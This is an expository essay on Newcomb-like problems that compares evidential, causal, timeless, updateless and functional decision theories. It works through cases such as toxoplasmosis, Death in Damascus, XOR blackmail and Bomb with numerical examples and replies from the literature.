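In Yudkowsky's chewing gum case, 89 percent of carriers of the gene who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 99 percent of carriers who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 90 percent of carriers but only 10 percent of the others chew gum. Then about 81 percent of chewers die, compared with 20 percent of non-chewers, even though chewing gum lowers the risk for both carriers and non-carriers.

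### Petting a kitten

Everitt and colleagues put numbers on the toxoplasmosis case. Half of all agents have the parasite. When offered a kitten, 80 percent of infected agents pet it, and so do 20 percent of healthy ones. Petting is worth 1 and the illness costs 10. It follows that 80 percent of those who pet the kitten have the parasite, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. A simple EDT calculation uses these percentages:

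Petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

Not petting: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

CDT uses the 50 percent chance of infection for both acts:

Petting: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

Not petting: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

EDT therefore forbids a harmless pleasure that CDT allows. Altair shows that an evidential agent accepts such a pleasure only if its value, divided by the harm of the illness, exceeds the difference in the probability of illness between those who accept and those who refuse. Here the ratio is 0.1 and the difference is 0.6, so EDT would forbid petting even if the correlation were much weaker.

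The parasite may influence how the agent decides, but the output of the agent's computation can't affect whether the parasite is there. Setting the output to "pet" or "don't pet" leaves the chance of infection at 50 percent, so TDT gives the same values as CDT, −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, and the agent pets the kitten.

An evidential agent can miss out on medical treatment as well as a moment's pleasure. Everitt and colleagues add a doctor who removes any parasite for a fee of 4. The agent must decide whether to visit the doctor before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. If it treats only its next act as evidence, it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3 and pays the fee. If it treats its whole plan as evidence, its plan to leave any kitten alone suggests that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and goes without treatment.

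### What sets Newcomb's problem apart

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they follow dominance in cases like these but not in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper thought there was no relevant difference. Causal decision theory supports this view, because the agent's choice affects neither the gene nor the forecast.

TDT distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum problem. A good forecast depends on the output of the agent's reasoning, whereas the gene does not. Even a causal agent has reason to commit to one-boxing before the forecast, and Yudkowsky points out that it has no similar reason to commit to avoiding gum. A causal theorist can accept this difference but consider it irrelevant once the forecast has been made.

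### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have their own way of allowing the kitten. It is Eells's argument about self-knowledge, known as the tickle defence, and it has three steps:

1. The parasite can lead a rational agent to pet the kitten only by changing its beliefs and desires.
2. The agent knows its beliefs and desires before it chooses.
3. Given that knowledge, petting is no further evidence of the parasite.

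The third step follows from the first two. If, among agents with the same beliefs and desires, the infected and the healthy are equally likely to pet the kitten, then those who pet it are no more likely to be infected than those who don't.

Huttegger explains the name "tickle defense" with an imaginary tickle in the little finger, which Newcomb's agent feels only when the million is in the box. Someone who noticed the tickle would learn nothing more about the box from their own choice. In the chocolate case, someone who notices the sudden craving already has evidence of a migraine, and eating the chocolate adds none, so they may as well enjoy it. Similarly, a dieter who knows how strong his appetite is learns less from eating a snack.

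To see how this works in numbers, suppose the parasite influences petting only through an urge that the agent can feel. These figures for 800 agents produce the same overall percentages as before:

| | Infected | Healthy | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the urge and pets | 315 | 35 | 90% |
| Feels the urge and refrains | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Feels no urge and pets | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Feels no urge and refrains | 35 | 315 | 10% |

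Of the 400 agents who pet the kitten, 320 (80 percent) have the parasite. But an agent who has noticed the urge has a 90 percent chance of being infected whichever act it chooses. For this agent, EDT values petting at 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8 and refraining at −9. For an agent without the urge, it values petting at 0 and refraining at −1. Petting is better by 1 in both cases, as it is under CDT.

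### Agents who do not know their own desires

David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who fall short of full rationality. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know how strong their desires are until they act.

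An evidential agent that only partly knows its own urge may still refuse to pet the kitten. By Altair's condition, it refuses as long as petting raises the probability of infection by more than 10 points. A vague sense of the urge might reduce that increase only from 60 points to 20.

Huttegger replies that real people can't fully meet the requirements of any decision theory. CDT, for example, requires probabilities for hypotheses about what causes what. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the theories, and that people may have access to their desires even if they can't put them into words. This is a fair way to compare ideals, but it doesn't fully answer Lewis. A causal agent can get the kitten case right without self-knowledge, because petting is better by 1 whatever the chance of infection.

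Eells also proposed that an agent who can't identify its motives could make a tentative decision, treat that decision as evidence, and then reconsider. Yudkowsky objects that the agent may have to sharply revise the probabilities of its own acts, and that the process isn't guaranteed to end.

### Learning about oneself by deliberating

Richard Jeffrey proposed that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation. By then, they know nearly everything about their situation that the act could reveal. If so, an evidential agent should judge its options from that position and take both boxes, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents of the box.

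Brian Skyrms tested this idea with a model of an agent deliberating about Newcomb's problem. The agent starts out undecided. As it deliberates, it becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher expected utility under EDT. While the agent is undecided, its choice is strong evidence about the box, but this evidence gradually disappears as the agent becomes certain of either act.

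An evidential agent prefers one-boxing as long as the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Suppose, for illustration, that this gap is 3.2 × t × (1 − t), where t is the agent's probability of two-boxing. An undecided agent has t = 0.5 and a gap of 0.8, so it leans towards one-boxing and t falls. When t reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are tied. If t fell any further, two-boxing would look better and t would rise again. The agent therefore stays almost sure, but never certain, that it will one-box. Only an agent that starts out more than 99.97 percent sure of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

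Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which pushes the agent out of its indecision. Huttegger objects that this changes the theory, because an agent's urgency is not one of its preferences. In his model, the gap closes because the agent keeps learning about its attitudes, whether or not it is close to a decision. An agent that reaches a tie keeps thinking, the gap falls below 0.001, and the agent comes to prefer two-boxing. It may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but it ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

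This result depends on the assumption that deliberation removes the correlation. Huttegger allows that it may not if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. He says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because it expects something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule to influence its choice. But a predictor could know more without any such influence, if she worked through the agent's reasoning before the agent did. An agent that knows all its beliefs and desires but has not yet worked out what follows from them can still learn something from its conclusion, though by then it has made its choice.

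### Death in Damascus

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, accepts that Huttegger's model makes EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem, but argues that it does not in general. Her example is an old puzzle in which Tereza meets Death in Damascus, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects to find her, and his predictions are very reliable. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

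| Tereza's choice | If Death goes to Damascus | If Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 10 |
| Fleeing | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99 percent of the time, a simple EDT calculation gives staying a value of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing a value of 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9. Tereza will probably die either way, so she stays and avoids the journey, which would lower her payoff by 1.

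CDT gives no such stable answer. If x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10x, so fleeing is better when x is below 0.45. As Tereza becomes confident that she will stay, x falls and she wants to flee, but becoming confident that she will flee raises x and makes her want to stay. Some causal theorists conclude that neither act is stable. Others have her deliberate until the two acts are equally good, which with these payoffs happens when her probability of fleeing is about 45 percent. Khan gives 47.4 percent, which doesn't fit her table, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

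In Huttegger's model, Tereza starts with a 1 percent probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and a 99 percent probability that he is there if she flees. Deliberation brings them together. Khan shows that staying and fleeing are equally good when the probabilities add up to 0.9. If they converge at the same speed, their sum remains 1, so staying is the better choice throughout. Tereza becomes certain that she will stay, even though a causal agent who was certain of staying would want to flee.

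Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because one-boxing and two-boxing are equally good when the two probabilities differ by 0.001. Deliberation reduces the difference to zero, so it must pass through 0.001 however quickly each probability changes. In Death in Damascus, the outcome depends on the sum of the two probabilities, which need not change. If the probabilities changed at other speeds, Tereza could reach the causal theorist's 45 percent, but the correlation would have to disappear at exactly the right moment, and Khan considers such an agreement forced.

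Khan's example also makes Huttegger's assumption look less plausible. By the end, Tereza is certain that she will stay in Damascus, yet she gives Death an even chance of being in Aleppo. Thinking about her own desires gives her no good reason to ignore his excellent record.

### The price of two-boxing

If deliberation did lead evidential agents to take both boxes, EDT would lose its best-known attraction, which is that its followers expect to leave with the million. Jeffrey also applied his proposal to the prisoner's dilemma, where the same reasoning would lead an evidential agent to defect against its copy. EDT would still have the advantage of not needing an account of causation, but it would give the same answers as CDT in these problems.

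Yudkowsky notes that when Eells wrote, most decision theorists thought two-boxing was rational, so leading EDT to two-box counted in the tickle defence's favor. One-boxers need a version of EDT that allows chewing the gum and still takes one box. Yudkowsky observes that they would need a reason to apply the tickle defence to the gum case but not to Newcomb's problem.

A craving can reveal the gene before the agent has decided anything, but the agent's desires may not reveal a forecast that depends on what it will conclude. If so, an evidential agent could chew gum and still take one box. Its choices would still depend on how well it knew itself, whereas TDT's recommendation in the gum case does not depend on self-knowledge.

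### Whether the correlation would survive

The statistics in these cases describe people who did not choose by the simple EDT calculation. If every agent used it, none would pet the kitten, infected or not, so refusing would not be evidence of health. These agents would average −5, while a population of causal agents would all pet the kitten and average −4.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about gum. If everyone followed CDT, or EDT with the tickle defence, they would start chewing as soon as they read the research. Chewing would no longer be evidence about which readers had the gene, even if the old correlation persisted among non-readers.

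To preserve the correlation, he imagines a gene that changes how its carriers make decisions. Non-carriers follow simple EDT and avoid gum, while carriers follow a different theory and chew it. An agent that knows which theory it follows can tell whether it has the gene before deciding whether to chew. An agent that doesn't know can still reason as TDT recommends: if everyone who decided as it does avoided gum, avoiding gum would not indicate that they lacked the gene, and more of them would die.

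Lapses could also preserve the correlation. Suppose all agents intend to refuse the kitten, but 8 percent of infected agents and 2 percent of healthy ones pet it anyway. Then 80 percent of those who pet it have the parasite, compared with about 48 percent of those who don't. The simple EDT calculation gives −7 for petting and about −4.8 for refusing, so the agents still refuse. But an agent that decides to pet the kitten after deliberating has not had a lapse, so the figures for lapses may be a poor guide to its chance of infection. Under EDT, the agent should refuse only if it has reason to think the correlation holds among agents who deliberate as it does.

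### Applying this to a new case

Where the theories disagree in an unfamiliar case depends first on what produces the correlation. If the act affects the correlated fact, as when a snack strengthens a habit, all the theories count that effect. For the rest of the correlation, it matters whether the fact depends on the output of the agent's reasoning, and whether the agent already knows enough to screen the correlation off.

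| | Not screened off by what the agent knows | Screened off by what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| The fact depends on the output of the agent's reasoning | EDT and TDT count the correlation, and CDT does not | TDT may still count it, and EDT and CDT do not |
| The fact depends only on a hidden cause | EDT counts the correlation, and CDT and TDT do not | None of the three counts it |

UDT agrees with TDT about hidden causes if it uses the same kind of graph. A version of UDT that treats the agent's whole policy as evidence can make the same error that led an agent to skip the doctor.

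Yudkowsky retells a case from Weiner (2004). Your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, and robots have rockets in their heels that fire only during a rescue. In similar incidents, every robot jumped in and almost no humans did. If one person in ten is a robot and 1 percent of humans jump, about 92 percent of those who jump are robots.

The correlation comes from the robots' programming, and the conclusion you reach does not affect whether you are a robot. Under CDT and TDT, your chance of having rockets is therefore 10 percent whether you jump or not. If the programming works through an impulse that you can feel, noticing the impulse changes that figure before you decide, and EDT then gives the same answer as the other two. If you can't detect any impulse, a simple EDT calculation gives you a 92 percent chance of having rockets if you jump. An EDT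 agent may jump because of that figure, while a CDT or TDT agent looks for a rope instead.

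## Comparing the theories by how their followers fare

People who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers often argue that CDT therefore gives bad advice, since anyone can see beforehand that its followers will end up poorer. Lewis reports the taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right about 90 percent of each group:

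| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 people get $1,001,000 | 900 people get $1,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average, but among people with the same contents in the opaque box, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes this point from Gibbard and Harper, who thought that a good predictor could make people rich by rewarding their irrationality. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) attributes a similar reply to the philosopher James Joyce, that a causal agent makes the best of whatever is in the box, while an evidential agent doesn't.

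Similarly, people who fly first class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying first-class tickets. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that the sign of a rational chooser is how much wealth they create in the long run, not how much they end up with.

An evidential theorist can accept the point about air travel, because a traveler who knows her bank balance learns nothing about it from buying a ticket. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the box, so its choice is still evidence about the contents. A fair comparison of the two groups should ignore differences in luck unrelated to their choices, but causal theorists count the contents of the box as luck and evidential theorists don't.

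Lewis argued that one-boxers need not accept that a predictor could reward irrationality whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave a million only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If they believe her, making that choice is strong evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational after all, and the story contradicts itself. She could reward irrationality in EDT's sense only by surprise, whereas two-boxers know what to expect and take the thousand anyway. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because each side can consistently keep its view.

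Yudkowsky and Soares object to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. They agree that some problems are rigged. A predictor could reward only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that alphabetical choice is rational. But Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. They add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. Their reply shows that the problem is not aimed at followers of CDT as such, but it does not show that the agent can affect the forecast once the predictor has made it, which causal theorists deny.

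### Paying to be bound

Before the predictor studies a causal agent, the agent would pay to be forced to take only one box. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, the agent would pay up to $799,000, the difference between the two averages in the table above. Once the predictor has finished, being forced to take one box would only cost the agent the $1,000 in the clear box, so the agent would pay to avoid being forced.

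Oesterheld and Conitzer think a causal theorist can easily defend this reversal, because the agent can no longer influence the box. An evidential agent reverses in the same way when both boxes are transparent, since it would pay for a binding commitment before looking but not after.

An agent that could rewrite its own program would not need to buy a restriction. A causal agent would make itself take one box only where the rewriting could still affect the prediction. Suppose it can rewrite itself on Tuesday and will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor scanned it on Monday, and the other will scan it on Wednesday. Rewriting itself can affect Wednesday's scan but not Monday's, so the agent adopts a program that takes both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. It does so even if the first predictor foresaw the rewriting, because the agent still can't change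 her forecast.

If both predictors are right 90 percent of the time, the rewritten agent expects $101,000 from the first problem and $900,000 from the second. A timeless agent one-boxes in both and expects $1,800,000 in total. The same cutoff applies to copies. The rewritten agent might cooperate with a copy made after Tuesday but would still defect against one made on Monday. Yudkowsky's claim that a causal agent would choose to imitate a timeless one is therefore true only of predictions and copies that the rewrite can influence.

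One response is to revise CDT so that an agent always does what it would have committed to at the start. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the start is hard to define. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the start is just before the agent's first decision, the revised theory recommends one-boxing only because the peppermint decision comes before the scan. Without that decision, the agent's first decision would come after the scan, and the theory would recommend two-boxing.

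### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer also looked for a case in which a causal agent could not explain its losses by a lack of opportunity. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her prediction is right 75 percent of the time.

A causal buyer holds the contents fixed. The seller always fills at least one box, so his probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and he must think at least one of them has a 50 percent chance or better of holding $3. Buying that box looks profitable:

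Expected gain under CDT: 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.50, or more

But whichever box he buys, it contains money only if the seller made a mistake:

Average gain of buyers: 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

An evidential agent uses the second calculation and keeps its money. So does a timeless agent, because the prediction depends on its reasoning. Once the causal buyer has paid, he agrees that buying was a mistake, since he then thinks the box is probably empty. Unlike a two-boxer, he could have avoided the loss by declining. The seller also has a financial reason to make the offer, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't profit by handing out millions.

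An extra offer makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller tells the buyer that he can pay $0.20 to avoid being offered the boxes on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, that the purchase will lose him $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

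The seller offers the way out before the sale because a buyer who foresaw a chance to return the box afterwards for a small fee might never buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think this order makes the reversal harder to defend than the one in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer has no influence over the contents on either day. He disagrees with his later self only because he treats his current choice differently from his future choices.

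One defense is that a careful buyer would be unpredictable, but he would have to be completely unpredictable. If the seller were right only 55 percent of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Buying would still look worth at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = $0.05, but the buyer would lose about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who can read his code can predict his choice.

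Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But she could announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees the buyer randomize. A causal buyer then has a reason to choose without a coin, and so faces the original problem again.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version of CDT he prefers, an act must still look best once the agent has decided on it. A buyer who decides on the first box thinks it is probably empty and prefers the second, and vice versa. Declining fails the same test, because once the buyer decides to decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential agent, who buys nothing.

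If she can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand the view that no option is permitted or forbidden. Paying $0.20 on Monday would then be reasonable for someone who knows he is likely to do something foolish on Tuesday. This defense avoids the charge that CDT recommends a losing purchase, but it may leave the theory with no advice in a simple case where refusing to buy seems obviously right.

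Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. The first box is probably empty under one set and the second under another, so he declines both. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still $1,000 better under every set. The repair keeps the main argument for two-boxing but gives up the usual assumption that an agent has one probability for each state.

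Causal agents turn down valuable things in other cases too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, Death's predictions are perfect, but for $1 the traveler can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Using it to choose a city gives a 50 percent chance of survival. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it already expects at least a 50 percent chance of surviving without the coin and won't pay the dollar. Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a case in which a causal agent declines a free $1,000 and gains nothing by doing so.

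### A letter about termites

In XOR blackmail, the case of the termite letter, an evidential agent loses money to a truthful and perfect predictor. She sends her demand for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. The table shows what happens to 10,000 owners who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse:

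| | 100 houses with termites | 9,900 houses without | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, pay $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Owners who would refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

Agents disposed to pay lose $990 more on average than those disposed to refuse, and paying does nothing to prevent termites. An evidential agent still pays once it has read the letter, because paying is then proof that the house has no termites. Causal, timeless and updateless agents all refuse.

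Yudkowsky and Soares use this case because the tickle defense does not help. Even if the owner knows all her own beliefs and desires, and knows that she is going to pay, her choice is still connected to the termites. They mention that an EDT agent can avoid paying if it is certain that it won't pay, because EDT then no longer assigns any value to paying. But someone else must then have worked out the right answer and convinced the agent that it would follow it. They credit Joyce with the objection that a theory that needs this kind of help can't be considered the correct account of rational choice.

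A defender of EDT can answer with the argument from riches. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The causal theorist will object that the payers were lucky to have sound houses, but one-boxers rejected the same objection about full boxes. One-boxers who think the owner should refuse therefore can't rely only on how well people do after making each choice. They must explain why the comparison should include owners who never got a letter.

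EDT's defenders can also point out that, before the letter came, an evidential agent would have paid up to $990 for a binding commitment to refuse, because refusing was then worth that much more than paying. It changes its mind because it has learned something, as it does when it looks into transparent boxes. This explains the change but does not remove the loss. Lewis's proof that nobody can predictably reward irrationality in EDT's sense applies to what the agent expects when it chooses, so it doesn't rule out losses that the agent could foresee earlier.

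Philosophers have built other cases to turn the argument from riches against EDT. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in which he thought evidential agents would predictably do worse, but Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, replied that his example was subtly incoherent. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He argues that one-boxers' higher returns show little, because for almost any two theories, one can find cases that favor either.

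### Bomb and Procreation

TDT and UDT recommend the choice that pays more in Newcomb's problem, the two-box sale and XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares go further for FDT and say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem where it loses to a rival. In one case that favors FDT, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

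Causal and evidential agents pay once they receive the demand, so they are worth blackmailing. An FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would leave it alone. If she instead mispredicts both payers and refusers with probability e, refusing costs 1,000,000e on average and paying costs 1,000(1 − e). Refusing is therefore better only if she errs less than about once in a thousand cases. With an error rate of 1 percent, FDT would recommend paying.

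Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to refusing to pay even when the blackmailer is that accurate. He asks the reader to imagine that paying $1 would prevent ruin and that nothing like this will ever happen again. He thinks the victim should obviously pay, because it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

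In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a more vivid example of the harm in refusing to update, a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put a bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to choose the right one, and she left a note saying that she had put the bomb there. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

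Causal and evidential agents take the right box and pay $100. A policy of taking the left box carries a 1 in 10^24 chance of death and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking the right box always costs $100, so the left-box policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10^26. UDT and FDT therefore recommend taking the left box even when the agent can see the bomb in it. TDT recommends the same if the agent treats the box's contents as depending on its computation, but not if it treats them as settled.

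Defenders reply that agents with this policy almost never find a bomb and nearly all of them save $100. That is a good reason to prefer the policy before the predictor acts. But the agent in the story has already read the note and will burn if they follow the policy, so saving $100 in nearly every other possible case gives them little reason to follow it.

In the comments on Schwarz's post, one reader argued that such bad outcomes are impossible if the predictor is perfect and rare if she is not, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doubted this was the right test. He preferred to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that measure,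 although he says he can't prove this measure is the right one.

Another defender, quoted by a commenter, suggests that a person facing blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of the real victim. This fits Bomb better than blackmail, because the predictor in Bomb ran a simulation. An agent that might be the simulation has a reason to choose left, since that would keep the bomb out of the real agent's box. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Even if the agent in Bomb should be less sure, the suggestion does not explain why someone certain of being real should take the bomb.

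Schwarz's own case, Procreation, does not involve a predictor at all. A man knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a life without children is worth 30 to him, a miserable life is worth 10, and not existing is worth 0. Let s be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same computation, and suppose his father would otherwise have had a child anyway. FDT then gives:

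Having a child: 10

Not having a child: 30 × (1 − s)

FDT recommends having the child if s is greater than two thirds. A man who follows CDT takes his existence as settled, so he compares 30 with 10 and decides against having the child. Among men in this position, those who follow CDT have much better lives.

The reader who defended FDT objected that the case leads to a regress. If every father had a child only because he reasoned as his son would, some first ancestor must have existed regardless of this reasoning. He would have had no reason to accept a miserable life, so the family would never have begun. This objection succeeds against a version in which every ancestor is certain to reason alike, but Schwarz's version needs only a significant chance that the father reasoned as his son does. A defender might also argue that sons of men who follow FDT are more likely to exist, but that counts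 as doing better only if the comparison includes people who were never born.

### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every problem, since someone could always punish its followers. They limit their claim to problems where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. Bomb seems to meet this condition, because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. They would presumably say that FDT wins there too, on average. Procreation less clearly meets the condition, because the father's choice counts as the agent's behavior only if behavior is defined as the output of a computation they share.

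Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule refers only to acts, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while causal and evidential agents may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think each agent should face a copy of itself instead, but they don't know how to translate problems this way in general.

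Schwarz argues that the condition favors FDT because it leaves "depends" undefined. Evidential theorists will say that an outcome depends on the choice even if the two are merely correlated, and EDT will then often do better than FDT. Causal theorists will answer that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent can't control. FDT may win in many problems if dependence includes shared computations, but that is FDT's own sense of dependence.

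Slepnev's bargaining game is another difficult example for the claim. An updateless agent that can predict a human perfectly gets only $1 out of $10, because the human knows it will give in to a demand for $9. A definition of fairness that excludes this game because the human exploits the agent's theory must still allow Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may also use what she knows about an agent's theory to forecast its choice.

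### Acts, policies and agents

Some of this disagreement may arise because the theories are answers to different questions. An agent can use CDT to find which act has the best effects now, and UDT to find which policy looked best beforehand. An engineer might instead want to know what kind of agent will do best over its lifetime. The answers can differ without contradicting each other. In Bomb, for example, taking the left box could have been the best policy even though the best act for an agent that sees the bomb could be to take the right one.

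Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider how an agent's dispositions affect the problems it will face, since an agent known to refuse blackmail will receive fewer demands. But he thinks the engineer could get this benefit by changing what a causal agent wants. A proud agent would rather suffer public disgrace than give in to a blackmailer, and an agent that cares as much about its copy's prison sentence as its own has a causal reason to stay silent. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such problems almost never arise.

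Barnett also separates the ideal theory of rational choice from the theory that would be best to program into an AI. An engineer may reasonably disregard Bomb because the AI will never face it. But an ideal theory must also handle problems that never arise, so defenders of UDT can't dismiss Bomb as unrealistic if they claim that UDT describes ideal rationality.

CDT also applies to the engineer's question of which agent to build, because building an agent has effects. A causal engineer who expects predictors to study the agent after its release would make it a one-boxer. The engineer would not design it to one-box against a predictor who had already made her forecast, for the same reason that limits the causal agent that rewrites itself on Tuesday. Separating the questions therefore does not end the dispute, because people who agree to ask which agent to build may still disagree about which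 effects or correlations to count.

A causal agent can also lose money by evaluating acts separately from plans. Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance is a two-stage example. The clear box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if an extremely accurate predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

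| Plan | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

By the time it places the bet, a causal agent is confident that the predictor was right, so it bets that she was. Whether it one-boxed or two-boxed, it would have done better by making the other choice and betting that she was wrong, whichever prediction she made. Ahmed argues that two-boxers should object to this, since they tell one-boxers never to choose an option they know is worse than another.

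Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that the principle applies only to what an agent can control now. When choosing boxes, the agent can't also choose its later bet, so it should treat that bet like another person's act. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect do worse than if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone. This reply is consistent with the case for two-boxing and also explains why the causal buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to protect himself from his own choice on Tuesday.

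An updateless theorist will say that an agent should not have to defend itself against its own future choices. If it can work out the best plan on Monday, it can remember that plan on Tuesday and follow it. The causal theorist can accept that the agent can do this, but will ask what reason it has on Tuesday to pass up a box that looks worth buying. The updateless theorist will answer that following the plan made the good outcome available. In Bomb, the same answer requires the agent to follow a plan whose benefits it already knows it won't receive.

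### Choosing whom to compare

In most of these cases, each theory's recommendation does best if one chooses the right group of people to average over:

| Problem | Everyone who faces the problem | People who have seen the same things | People for whom the hidden facts are also the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxers do best | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Transparent Newcomb | Those who would leave the thousand | Those who take both boxes | Those who take both boxes |
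| The two-box sale | Those who buy nothing | Those who buy nothing | Those who buy a full box |
| XOR blackmail | Those who would refuse | Those who pay | Those who refuse |
| Bomb | Those who would go left | Those who go right | Those who go right |

The three columns give the recommendations of UDT, EDT and CDT, except that a causal buyer can't tell which box is full. Comparing payoffs cannot by itself show which column to use. Averages can also mislead when a hidden cause sorts people into groups. In the toxoplasmosis case, people who pet the kitten do worse on average than those who don't, because more of them have the parasite, but an updateless agent would still pet it.

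Payoffs can show how well a kind of agent will do once someone has specified the environment and the measure of success, which may be all an engineer needs. They can also show that others can profit by exploiting a theory's followers, as the seller and the letter writer do. The $0.20 payment is especially awkward for CDT because the buyer would have done better to refuse both offers, whatever was in the boxes. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on counting evidence as CDT's rivals do, but it does assume that the buyer should be judged on Monday and Tuesday together, which Schwarz denies.

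## Simulated and trained agents in Newcomb-like problems

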